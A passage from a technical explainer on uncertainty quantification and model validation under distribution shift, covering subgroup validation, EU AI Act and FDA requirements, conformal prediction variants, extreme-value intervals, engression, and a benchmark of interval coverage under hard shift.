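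- It fails if the relation between input and outcome changes. If a new strain of the disease doubles the risk for old patients, the 40% is wrong whatever the mix of ages.
- It needs overlap between training and deployment. If the first clinic had no old patients, w would be infinite for them and no combination of groups could approximate it.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the method to changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes by defining groups on both together. The collection must then contain the density ratio between the training distribution and each target distribution, as a function of inputs and outcomes. A developer therefore has to foresee how the relation might change, which is much harder than foreseeing a change in the mix of ages.

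### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in medical devices, hiring and credit. Article 10, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Providers must also examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and identify gaps that prevent compliance.

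Article 15(1), as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Commission's summary of *Article 15* adds that the instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics.

Neither article sets a minimum number of cases per group, and neither requires providers to correct for multiple comparisons or report the worst group's score. A provider could declare 95% overall accuracy under Article 15 without mentioning the group with 80% accuracy, though that would be hard to reconcile with the duty to look for biases under Article 10.

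These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, starts them on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The amendment also affects whether providers may hold the data that subgroup validation requires. European law gives special protection to data on ethnicity and health, among other things. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. Organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, may do the same under the same safeguards. All of them must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the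 retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A provider that wants to repeat the validation after a later shift may therefore have to collect the sensitive attributes again.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance with an appendix on performance validation. The FDA labels it non-binding and "not for implementation". The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, but it deals with plans for changing a device's software. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FDA did not require tests of clinical AI at outside sites and relied on the manufacturer's assessment. A hospital that wants scores by subgroup should ask the manufacturer for them, along with the number of cases in each subgroup, and repeat the measurement on its own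 patients.

### Groups with no cases

Every method in this section divides or reweights cases the analyst already has, so none can validate a model on a group that is absent from the data. As n approaches zero, the Wilson interval widens until it spans 0% to 100%, and partial pooling returns the average of the other groups, which looks like a result but contains no information about the missing group. Slice discovery can't cluster missing images, and the multicalibration guarantee does not apply.

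Ordinary data cleaning can create such a gap. Yang and colleagues removed patients under 18 and over 80 from their skin and eye datasets because each of these age groups made up less than 3% of the images. This is reasonable in a study that compares training methods. But if a clinic used one of these models on an 85-year-old, the published results would not cover that patient's age group, and a table of subgroup scores would not show the omission unless it included a row for that group.

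The analyst should list the groups based on the people and conditions expected in deployment, then compare the list with the data. A group with no cases stays in the table, with a count of zero and an interval from 0% to 100%. The developers can then collect cases, exclude the group from the model's intended use, or have the model abstain for it. They can also run a held-out test on the nearest group they have, such as patients in their seventies, to get a rough idea of the risk for patients over 80.

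## Making prediction intervals widen for extreme inputs

A prediction interval should widen as the input moves away from the training data, until it is plainly too wide to act on, just as an accuracy interval is wider for a group with few cases. Most intervals do not do this by themselves. At an extreme input, the prediction can miss the outcome because of ordinary noise, because the model was fitted to limited data, or because the model has the wrong shape there. A method can estimate the first two sources of error from the training data. But as the argument about two functions showed, the training data contain no evidence about the shape outside their range, so an interval allows for a wrong shape only if someone adds an assumption about how wrong it can be.

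### Intervals that come with the model

In linear regression, the standard error of a prediction for a new case at x is

s√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where s is the residual standard error, n is the number of training cases and x̄ is their mean input. The 1 stands for the noise in the new outcome. The other two terms are the leverage of x, which grows with the squared distance from the mean because an error in the slope does more damage further out.

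For example, a training set might have 100 cases with a mean of 20, a standard deviation of 5 and a residual error of 4. The sum of squared deviations from the mean is then 99 × 25 = 2,475.

| x | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction standard error | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.33 | 5.15 |

At x = 40, four standard deviations above the mean, the interval is only 8% wider than at the mean. Its width doesn't double until x is about 107. The interval keeps widening as x increases, but slowly, because the formula assumes that the relation is a straight line and allows only for errors in the line's height and slope.

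Suppose the true relation also has a small curved term, 0.02(x − 20)². Within two standard deviations of the mean, this adds at most 2 to the outcome, and a standard test for curvature on 100 cases would miss it more than half the time. At x = 40 it adds 8. The fitted line absorbs 0.5 of that, so its prediction is too low by 7.5 on average, and the 95% interval of about ±8.6 contains only about 60% of outcomes.

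A Gaussian process replaces the line with a flexible curve. The analyst assumes in advance that the function's values have a certain mean and a standard deviation τ, and that its values at two inputs a distance d apart have a correlation that falls with d. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is called the length scale. With a single exact observation at the edge of the data, the standard deviation of the function at a distance d is

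τ√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)).

This is 47% of τ at half a length scale, 80% at one and 99% at two. More observations near the edge delay the rise, but it still levels off at τ. Meanwhile, the prediction returns to the prior mean. If that mean is 50 and τ is 10, the 95% interval for the function far outside the data is 50 ± 19.6, whether the input is 45 °C or 450 °C. The analyst either chose that width before seeing any data or estimated it from ordinary inputs.

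A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its variance at x is the average noise variance that the networks predict, plus the variance of their predictions. Shen and Meinshausen suggest that the wide scatter of neural networks' predictions outside the training range could be used to estimate uncertainty. But the interval widens only where the networks disagree, and networks with the same data and design can make the same error. For example, the five weather networks trained without strong cyclones all forecast Hurricane Lee to be much weaker than it was.

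A quantile regression forest takes its interval from the training outcomes that fall in the same leaves of its decision trees as the new input. If no tree splits on temperature above 28 °C, otherwise identical inputs at 29 °C, 45 °C and 450 °C reach the same leaves and get the same interval. The interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest outcomes in the training data, so it can never include a new record high or low.

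### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets the width from the errors that a model makes on a calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which works with any model:

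1. Split the labelled data into a training part and a calibration part with n cases.
2. Fit the model f to the training part only.
3. Give each calibration case a score that is higher when the prediction is worse, such as |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|.
4. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. For a new input x, include every outcome whose score would be at most q. With the absolute error as the score, this gives f(x) ± q.

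With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 8 megawatts, the 95% interval is the prediction plus or minus 8 megawatts. With fewer than 19 cases, k is larger than n, and the interval has to be unbounded.

The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The probability that it is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, this probability exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). The argument makes no assumption about the model or the noise, so a poor model leads to wide intervals but does not push coverage below 1 − α.

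The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for a fixed calibration set. With 99 calibration cases and a 95% target, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in twenty leads to a true coverage below 91%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

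The basic method's guarantee does not apply to a day hotter than every calibration day, because such a day is not exchangeable with the calibration days. Its interval is also ±8 megawatts at every temperature, so it does not widen for extreme inputs.

### Letting the width vary with the input

Conformalised quantile regression starts from a model that predicts a range. The analyst trains the model to estimate a low quantile t_lo(x) and a high quantile t_hi(x) of the outcome, such as the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Training for the quantile γ uses the pinball loss, which equals γ times the distance between outcome and estimate when the outcome is above the estimate, and (1 − γ) times that distance when it is below. For the 97.5% quantile, an estimate that is too low therefore gets 39 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate up until only 2.5% of outcomes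 exceed it.

The fitted quantiles may be wrong, so the analyst corrects them on the calibration set. The score is

s(x, y) = max{t_lo(x) − y, y − t_hi(x)},

which is negative if the outcome lies inside the range and positive if it lies outside. With q chosen as before, the final interval runs from t_lo(x) − q to t_hi(x) + q. If the model predicts a range of 40 to 60 and q is 3, the interval is 37 to 63. The same 3 applies at every input, so any widening has to come from the quantile model. Past the data, quantile trees keep a constant range, while two straight quantile lines that spread apart within the data go on spreading.

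Another approach divides the error by an estimate of difficulty, u(x). The score becomes |y − f(x)| / u(x), and the interval becomes f(x) ± q·u(x). Angelopoulos and Bates allow u to be any function that is larger where uncertainty is greater, such as a predicted standard deviation. The spread of an ensemble would also work. Pasche and colleagues caution that scaling by an estimated standard deviation tends to understate how much the spread varies between inputs.

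The analyst can let u grow with distance from the training data, for instance u(x) = 1 + cd, where d is how far x lies past the last training value. However, the analyst can't use the calibration set to choose c. Its inputs come from the training range, so d is zero for all of them and q is the same whatever c is. Ten units past the data, the interval is twice as wide as at the edge if c = 0.1 and eleven times as wide if c = 1, but both have the same coverage on the calibration set. To choose between them, the analyst needs either cases from a held-out regime or a reason from outside the data.

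### Average coverage and coverage at each input

Conformal methods guarantee marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all inputs. A 95% interval can meet this guarantee while containing 98% of outcomes on the milder 95% of days and only 38% on the hottest 5%, because 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 38% = 95%. It would then miss 62% of outcomes on the hottest days, which are the days the operators wanted it for.

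Coverage at each input separately would solve this, but no useful method can guarantee it for every possible distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at any input with zero probability, which includes every exact value of a continuous temperature. Much as in the argument about two functions, the outcomes at exactly 31.274 °C could be anything without changing the data, because the calibration set almost certainly has no case at that temperature.

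Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, look for a middle way. They start from the fact that coverage at every input is equivalent to the condition

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. They then require this only for the functions in a class that the analyst chooses:

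- If the class contains only constants, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage.
- If it contains a function that is 1 on hot days and 0 otherwise, the condition also requires the right coverage on hot days.
- If it contains the density ratio of a covariate shift, the interval has the right coverage after that shift.

To meet the condition, Gibbs and colleagues replace the single threshold q with one that depends on x. They fit this threshold to the scores by quantile regression on the functions in the class, and they repeat the fit for each candidate outcome of the new case, with that case included. Weighted conformal prediction needs one particular shift specified in advance, whereas this method handles every shift described by a non-negative function in the class at once. The coverage is exact only if the class is finite-dimensional. For richer classes, they estimate the coverage under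 each shift instead of guaranteeing it.

With groups as the class, a version of the method has coverage of at least 1 − α in every group and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / [(n + 1) · P(group)].

If there are ten groups and one contains 5% of cases, the margin for that group is 20 percentage points with 999 calibration cases and 2 points with 9,999. With 999 cases, the upper limit on coverage is therefore above 100%, and the group's intervals could be much wider than necessary. If a group has no calibration cases, the fit does not limit its threshold, and the interval is unbounded.

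The class can't include a hard shift, because each f produces a deployment distribution by multiplying the training density, and multiplying a density of zero leaves it at zero.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction restores average coverage after a particular shift if the analyst knows or can estimate the density ratio w(x) for that shift. Its formula follows from a small change to the ranking argument. If the n calibration cases and the new case all come from the training distribution and are shuffled together without labels, each is equally likely to be the new one.

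Now let the new case come from the deployment distribution. The probability density of the whole set, with case i as the new one, is proportional to q(xᵢ) times the product of p(xⱼ) over all the other cases. This equals w(xᵢ) times the product of p over all the cases. Covariate shift leaves P(Y∣X) unchanged, so the outcomes add the same factor whichever case is new. The probability that case i is the new one is therefore

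w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)],

where x is the new input. The threshold is the smallest score at which the calibration cases with scores up to that point have a total probability of at least 1 − α. The new case has a share as well, w(x) divided by the same sum. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.

If the share of the new case is larger than α, all the calibration cases together cannot reach 1 − α, and the interval is unbounded. This happens when

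w(x) > α/(1 − α) · [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)].

With 99 calibration cases of weight 1 and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 × 99 / 0.95 ≈ 5.2.

| Weight of the new case | Error that sets the width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95th smallest of 99 |
| 2 | 96th |
| 3 | 97th |
| 4 | 98th |
| 5 | 99th, the largest |
| Above 5.2 | None: the interval is unbounded |

So the interval grows up to the largest error in the calibration set and then jumps to infinity, with no intermediate widths for inputs slightly beyond the data. The weight also measures only how rare the input was in training, not how large the model's errors are there.

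An unbounded interval is correct for an input outside the training support, where the true weight is infinite. In practice the weights have to be estimated, which Tibshirani and colleagues did by training a classifier to separate training inputs from deployment inputs. They used p̂/(1 − p̂) as the weight, where p̂ is the predicted probability that an input comes from deployment. On the aerofoil data from the first section, average coverage after the shift was 91.0% with either logistic regression or a random forest as the classifier, about the same as with the true weights.

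The random forest sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which meant an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. But if 99 calibration cases each have weight 1, capping the weights at 5 would make every 95% interval finite, even for an input unlike anything in the training data. Logistic regression has a related weakness, because it can give a moderate, finite weight to an input that the training distribution could never produce.

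### Adaptive conformal inference

If outcomes arrive soon after each prediction, the width can respond to the misses themselves. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a running error level αₜ and use it in place of α when they compute the interval at time t. After the outcome arrives, they update it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A lower αₜ means a wider interval. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so it takes 19 successes to undo one miss. Six misses in a row take αₜ from 0.05 to −0.007. Once it is below zero the interval is unbounded, and it stays so for the next 14 predictions while αₜ climbs back to zero.

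The guarantee requires no assumption about the data. An unbounded interval cannot miss, so αₜ never falls below −γ, and for a similar reason it never rises above 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates then shows that after T predictions the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

In the example this is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and about 1 point after 10,000.

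Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, with a target coverage of 90% and γ = 0.005, and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals with a fixed α failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals varied no more than chance would explain. Of the 12 stocks they examined, they show four on which the fixed method clearly failed, and they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

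This protects well against a slow or lasting change but does little for a sudden extreme. On the first day of a heatwave there have been no misses, so the interval is no wider than the day before. If the heatwave ends after six misses, the unbounded intervals fall on the mild days that follow, because αₜ depends on recent errors and not on x. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so if 3% of days are extreme, the method could miss on every one of them and still reach 95% coverage. When outcomes take months to arrive, as with the remaining life of an engine, the update comes too late to help.

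A large step size γ makes the interval width swing widely, while a very small one leaves the method much like a fixed interval. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports that performance is highly sensitive to this choice and lists four later variants designed to reduce this sensitivity. Gibbs and Candès also derived results about coverage at individual times, but *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that much of the theory in the 2021 paper needs two further assumptions. One of them is that the distribution with which the method compares new scores stays fixed, but under shift the analyst should be updating it with recent data.

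### Bounding the curvature

For an input past the data whose outcome is not yet known, an analyst can state an assumption about the function and calculate the width that follows from it. Suppose that the slope of the true function changes by at most M per unit of input. At a distance t past the last training value, the slope can then differ by at most Mt from its value at the edge. Adding up these differences from 0 to d shows that the function lies within

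M d² / 2

of the straight line that touches it at the edge. In the regression example, the curved term 0.02(x − 20)² has M = 0.04. If the data end at x = 30, the function at x = 40 is within 0.04 × 10² / 2 = 2 of that line, and at x = 60 it is within 18.

The line in this formula is the tangent at the edge, not a regression line through all the data. The regression line has the average slope of the whole range, which is why its prediction at x = 40 was off by 7.5 and not by 2. The analyst has to estimate the slope at the edge from the few cases there, and the interval should allow for error in that estimate too. If the slope could be off by b, and q covers the noise and any error in the height of the line, the half-width is

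q + bd + M d²/2.

With q = 8, b = 0.3 and M = 0.04, this gives half-widths of 13 at x = 40 and 35 at x = 60. The 95% interval from ordinary linear regression has half-widths of about 8.6 and 10.2 at the same inputs.

A bound on the slope, such as the 3 megawatts per degree in the first section, gives a half-width that grows in proportion to d. The curvature bound is usually tighter just past the edge, where d² is small, and the slope bound is tighter further out. An engineer who can justify both may use whichever is narrower at each distance.

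The value of M has to come from physical knowledge or from similar equipment observed under more extreme conditions. The greatest curvature within the training range is at best a starting point, since the function may bend more sharply outside it. No finite M allows for an abrupt change in slope, such as when a safety valve opens at 40 °C. The formula also assumes that the noise is no larger outside the training range than inside it. The formula's advantage is that people can see and dispute its assumptions, which is harder when the interval's width comes from the initial weights of a neural network.

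### Extreme outcomes at ordinary inputs

Extreme inputs and extreme outcomes are different problems that need different assumptions. The input is extreme if we want a 95% interval for a 45 °C day when the records stop at 40 °C. A 99.99% interval for an ordinary spring day involves extreme outcomes, because it must reach far into the tail of possible outcomes under familiar conditions. A flood forecast may involve both problems at once.

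Ordinary conformal prediction handles extreme outcomes badly. As Pasche and colleagues explain, the interval is infinite whenever α is below 1/(n + 1), so a 99.99% interval needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. They use extreme value theory to do with fewer. Under mild conditions, the part of a distribution above a high threshold u is close to a generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Pasche and colleagues fit it to the largest 5% of the calibration scores, which gives the score that a new case exceeds with probability α:

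q = u + (σ/ξ) · [(0.05/α)^ξ − 1].

Suppose that 5% of errors are above 8 megawatts and that σ is 2. The threshold then depends heavily on the shape:

| Confidence | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 17.6 | 22.9 |
| 99.99% | 25.2 | 44.3 |

A small calibration set may not be enough to distinguish a shape parameter of 0.1 from one of 0.3. Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold instead of the best estimate. For an overall confidence of 99.9%, they could use the 99.95% upper confidence limit on the 99.95% quantile.

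Pasche and colleagues applied the method to the river Aare in Bern, forecasting the next day's flow from earlier flow and rainfall. They calibrated it on ten years of daily data and tested it on the following 38 years. At the two highest confidence levels, ordinary conformal intervals were infinite, while the new intervals were finite and met their coverage targets with every underlying model tested. But at 99.99% confidence, intervals with exactly the right coverage would miss only about 1.4 times in 38 years. Even if the true miss rate were twice the target, there would be about a 23% chance of seeing at most one miss, assuming misses are independent. The simulations are stronger evidence about coverage because the researchers could compute its true value. In the simulations, the version they recommend fell slightly short of its target in only one setting, at 99.999% confidence.

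The method extends the tail of the errors but not the range of the inputs. It has no finite-sample guarantee, and it still assumes that errors in deployment resemble those in calibration, apart from differences that weights can correct. Pasche and colleagues used such weights to correct for seasonal differences but left out the years after 1999 because of a major distribution shift. For rainfall heavier than any on record, the interval's width depends on how the underlying quantile model extrapolates, and the calibration scores contain no errors from such days.

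### Engression

Engression, the method that Shen and Meinshausen propose, tries to learn about inputs past the edge from the noise in the training data. Most regression models assume Y = g(X) + η, with the noise η added to the outcome. Engression assumes

Y = g(X + η),

with the noise added to the input before the function g acts on it. Suppose, for example, that electricity demand depends on the temperature in a city, while the records contain the temperature at its airport, which can differ by up to 3 °C. On a day when the airport reads 38 °C, the highest value on record, the city may be at 41 °C. The demand on such days then reveals how g behaves up to 41 °C.

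To use this information, a model must fit the whole distribution of outcomes at each input and not only the average. Engression trains a neural network g(x, ε) that takes a random number ε along with the input and returns a possible outcome. Its training loss is

E|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ E|g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|,

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The term on the left is smaller when the simulated outcomes are close to the real one, and the subtracted term rewards spread between them, so that the network does not simply predict the median. For an interval at x, the analyst draws many values of ε and takes quantiles of the results. The interval widens where g is steeper, because the same error in the input then makes a larger difference to the outcome.

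If g is strictly monotone and smooth, the noise has the same symmetric distribution at every input, and the model is otherwise correct, unlimited data determine g up to a distance η_max past the edge of the training data, where η_max is the largest possible noise. Suppose the plant's engineers also know that demand never falls as the temperature rises and never grows by more than 3 megawatts per degree. Four degrees past the record, ordinary regression leaves a range of 3 × 4 = 12 megawatts in which the median could lie. With noise of up to 3 °C, engression narrows that range to 3 × (4 − 3) = 3 megawatts.

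The data determine the quantile at level a only up to a distance of η_max − Q(a) past the edge of the training data, where η_max is the largest value of the noise and Q(a) is the noise's quantile at level a. If the noise is equally likely to take any value between −3 and 3 °C, the data determine the median up to 41 °C and the 2.5% quantile up to 43.85 °C, but the 97.5% quantile only up to 38.15 °C. Past the record temperature, the data therefore give almost no support for the upper end of the demand interval, which matters most in a heatwave.

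In simulations that met the assumptions, the training inputs ended at 2 and the noise reached about 2 in either direction. Engression recovered the median almost exactly up to about 4 and then began to diverge from it. Shen and Meinshausen also ran 590 tests on real data. Each test predicted one variable from another and cut the data at a quantile of the predictor, so that every test case lay outside the training range. The table shows how often each method's squared error was more than 30% above that of the best method in the same test, with the settings of the neural networks chosen by cross-validation on the training data:

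| Method | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Engression | 12% |
| Neural network, absolute error | 22% |
| Linear regression | 34% |
| Neural network, squared error | 41% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% |

These are errors of point predictions, so they do not measure how often an interval would have contained the outcome. They do suggest that the noise assumption is useful for many real datasets, although the comparison comes from the method's developers.

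If the noise is added after the function g is applied, the data contain no information about g beyond the training range, so engression cannot learn its shape there. Shen and Meinshausen analyse such a case, in which the true curve is quadratic and the training inputs take only two values. As the data grow, engression's fit approaches a straight line. They consider this a useful fallback because an unconstrained curve can be arbitrarily wrong, but an interval around that line would not account for the curvature, just as the linear regression interval did not at x = 40.

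## How well intervals hold up beyond the training range

Tests on held-out regimes show how the methods from the previous section behave where they have no training data. In an October 2026 preprint, Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven public engineering datasets, using the random, soft and hard splits described earlier. They tuned every method on the training data alone and repeated each run with five random seeds. Every interval had a target coverage of 95%.

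### Judging coverage together with width

A method can reach full coverage by returning enormous intervals, so Lawal and colleagues also report the average width, divided by the range of outcomes in the whole dataset. A width of 0.1 means that the interval spans a tenth of that range. They combine coverage and width in the Winkler score. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, the score is

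(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y lies inside. Lower scores are better. With α = 0.05, the interval pays 40 times the distance for each miss. An interval from 440 to 460 megawatts scores 20 if the output is 450, but 20 + 40 × 3 = 140 if the output is 463. An interval from 430 to 470 scores 40 in both cases.

The factor 2/α makes the expected score lowest at the correct limits. For a 95% interval the factor is 40, so raising the upper limit u by a small amount δ adds δ to the interval's width and subtracts 40δ from the penalty whenever the outcome is above u. These two changes balance on average when outcomes exceed u with probability 1/40, or 2.5%, as they should at the upper limit of a 95% interval.

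Intervals with a good Winkler score can still miss too many outcomes to be safe to use. Under soft shift, NGBoost, a boosted-tree model, had the best average rank because its intervals were narrow, even though they covered only 81% of outcomes. On one dataset under hard shift, the best-scoring method's intervals contained 32% of outcomes, and the other methods did worse.

### From the random split to hard shift

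The Bayesian network in the table below learns a distribution over each of its weights. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this by switching off random parts of a network at each prediction. NGBoost predicts a mean and a spread, while the LightGBM trees and the quantile network predict the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles directly. The conformal Gaussian process divides each error by the standard deviation that the process predicts, and the other three conformal methods use LightGBM trees. All figures are averages over the seven datasets, but the hard-shift figure for weighted conformal prediction covers only the cases where it gave an interval.

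| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile regression forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
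| LightGBM quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

On the random split, the four conformal methods had at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset, as guaranteed. Under soft shift, most coverage averages fell only a little, but for ten of the methods the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. In three datasets the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, so the worst one tends to be the band furthest from the training data. Some of the gap is due to chance, because the lowest of several measurements is below their average even when true coverage is the same in every group. With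 five groups of 400 cases each and a true coverage of 91%, the lowest would be just under 2 points below the average.

Under hard shift, coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Average coverage was 46% in the five datasets where the held-out cases lie past the training range of an input, and 81% in the other two (jet engines with a new fault and an air-quality sensor in winter).

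Coverage generally fell more where the typical point error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across all pairs of method and dataset. That error grew 1.4-fold for the power plant and 70-fold for a dataset of yacht hulls. The methods with the smallest point errors under hard shift all use trees, but their intervals had not widened as their errors grew, and contained only 40% to 55% of outcomes.

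No method consistently outperformed the others. A test for systematic differences in Winkler rank gave p = 0.63, but with only seven datasets it could easily miss a real difference.

### Why the intervals failed

**Tree-based intervals stay where they were at the edge of the training range.** The Energy dataset contains simulated buildings whose heating load rises with the share of glazing. Lawal and colleagues trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested on buildings with 40%. A quantile regression forest and conformalised quantile regression both predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the same as at 25%. The true average was 25.4, so the predictions were off by only about a tenth, but their intervals contained just 2% to 4% of outcomes. Conformal calibration could not correct this because it set the interval width from errors at glazing levels where the trees were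 accurate.

The yacht data are more extreme. The outcome is a hull's resistance in water, which rises steeply once the Froude number, a measure of speed relative to hull length, passes 0.35. When the training data went only up to that point, every tree-based method had zero coverage.

**Gaussian process intervals contained every outcome in the Naval data but were very wide.** The Naval dataset comes from a simulation of a ship's gas turbine, and the model predicts how far the turbine's compressor has decayed. At speeds above the training range, the intervals from a Gaussian process with the correlation exp(−d²/2ℓ²) from the previous section contained every outcome. They were on average 1.99 times as wide as the full range of decay values in the data, so the highest and lowest recorded values would have given an engineer tighter bounds.

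How much the intervals widen depends on the kernel, the rule for how correlation falls with distance. When Lawal and colleagues used the training data to select the kernel, they always got a Matérn kernel on Naval, which allows rougher functions. Coverage there dropped to 80% and width to 1.39. On Energy, the same tuning raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

**The deep ensemble's intervals were wider where its errors were larger, but they were still too narrow.** Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between interval width and error size across datasets was 0.65 for the ensemble and about 0.22 for the tree-based quantile methods. However, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained only 60% of outcomes. If errors are normally distributed, the intervals would have to be about 2.3 times as wide (1.96/0.84) to contain 95%.

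Lawal and colleagues did not test whether rescaling the widths on training-range data would help, and they list this as a limitation. A single multiplier probably would not help, because the ensemble already had 96% coverage on the random split and a multiplier fitted there would be close to 1. An analyst needs outcomes from the new regime to find the multiplier of 2.3.

### Weighted conformal prediction and its abstentions

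Weighted conformal prediction returns an unbounded interval when the new case has too much weight relative to the calibration cases. Lawal and colleagues count this as an abstention. The table compares the frequency of abstentions with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², computed over the calibration cases.

| Dataset | Effective size, soft | Abstained, soft | Effective size, hard | Abstained, hard | Coverage when answering, hard |
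|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% | None answered |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% | None answered |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% | None answered |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

On the five datasets with inputs past the training range, the method abstained on an average of 98% of cases. No calibration case resembled those inputs, so a finite interval would have had no guarantee.

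Under soft shift, the effective sample size explains the abstentions. A 95% interval is unbounded when the new case's weight exceeds 1/19 of the calibration cases' total weight, Σw. New cases come from the deployment distribution, where the average weight is about Σw² / Σw. Dividing this by Σw gives Σw² / (Σw)², the reciprocal of the effective sample size, so the average new case reaches the 1/19 limit when the effective sample size is about 19. Energy and Yacht had smaller effective sample sizes than this and lost more than half their predictions to abstention, while the four datasets with effective sample sizes above 120 lost almost none.

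The calculation fails when the calibration cases don't overlap with the new ones. The effective sample size can miss this failure because it measures only how evenly the weights are spread over the calibration cases, and they can be spread evenly because none of those cases resembles the new ones. On Naval under hard shift, the effective sample size was 86, which looks adequate, but the method abstained every time. An operator who monitors the effective sample size should therefore monitor the abstention rate as well.

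The effective sample size can also mislead when the training and deployment data overlap. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three shifts with the same effective sample size and finds that the sampling variance at the 90% level differs by a factor of two, depending on whether the large weights fall on cases with large or small errors.

Better estimates of the weights would not have reduced abstention. Lawal and colleagues could test this because their soft split gives the exact weights. On the six datasets with a numerical shift variable (all but the jet engines), the method abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones, and coverage was about the same. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) supports this finding with a lower bound showing that part of the loss of precision comes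 from the shift itself.

The remaining finite intervals can still miss the outcome. On Concrete, the model predicts the strength of specimens more than 28 days old from younger ones. Weighted conformal prediction gave finite intervals for about eight cases per seed, and only 67% of them contained the outcome. This figure is rough because it comes from only about 40 intervals, some of them probably for the same specimens. But it is far enough below 95% that an operator should not take a finite interval as evidence that the input is safe.

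### When the inputs look familiar

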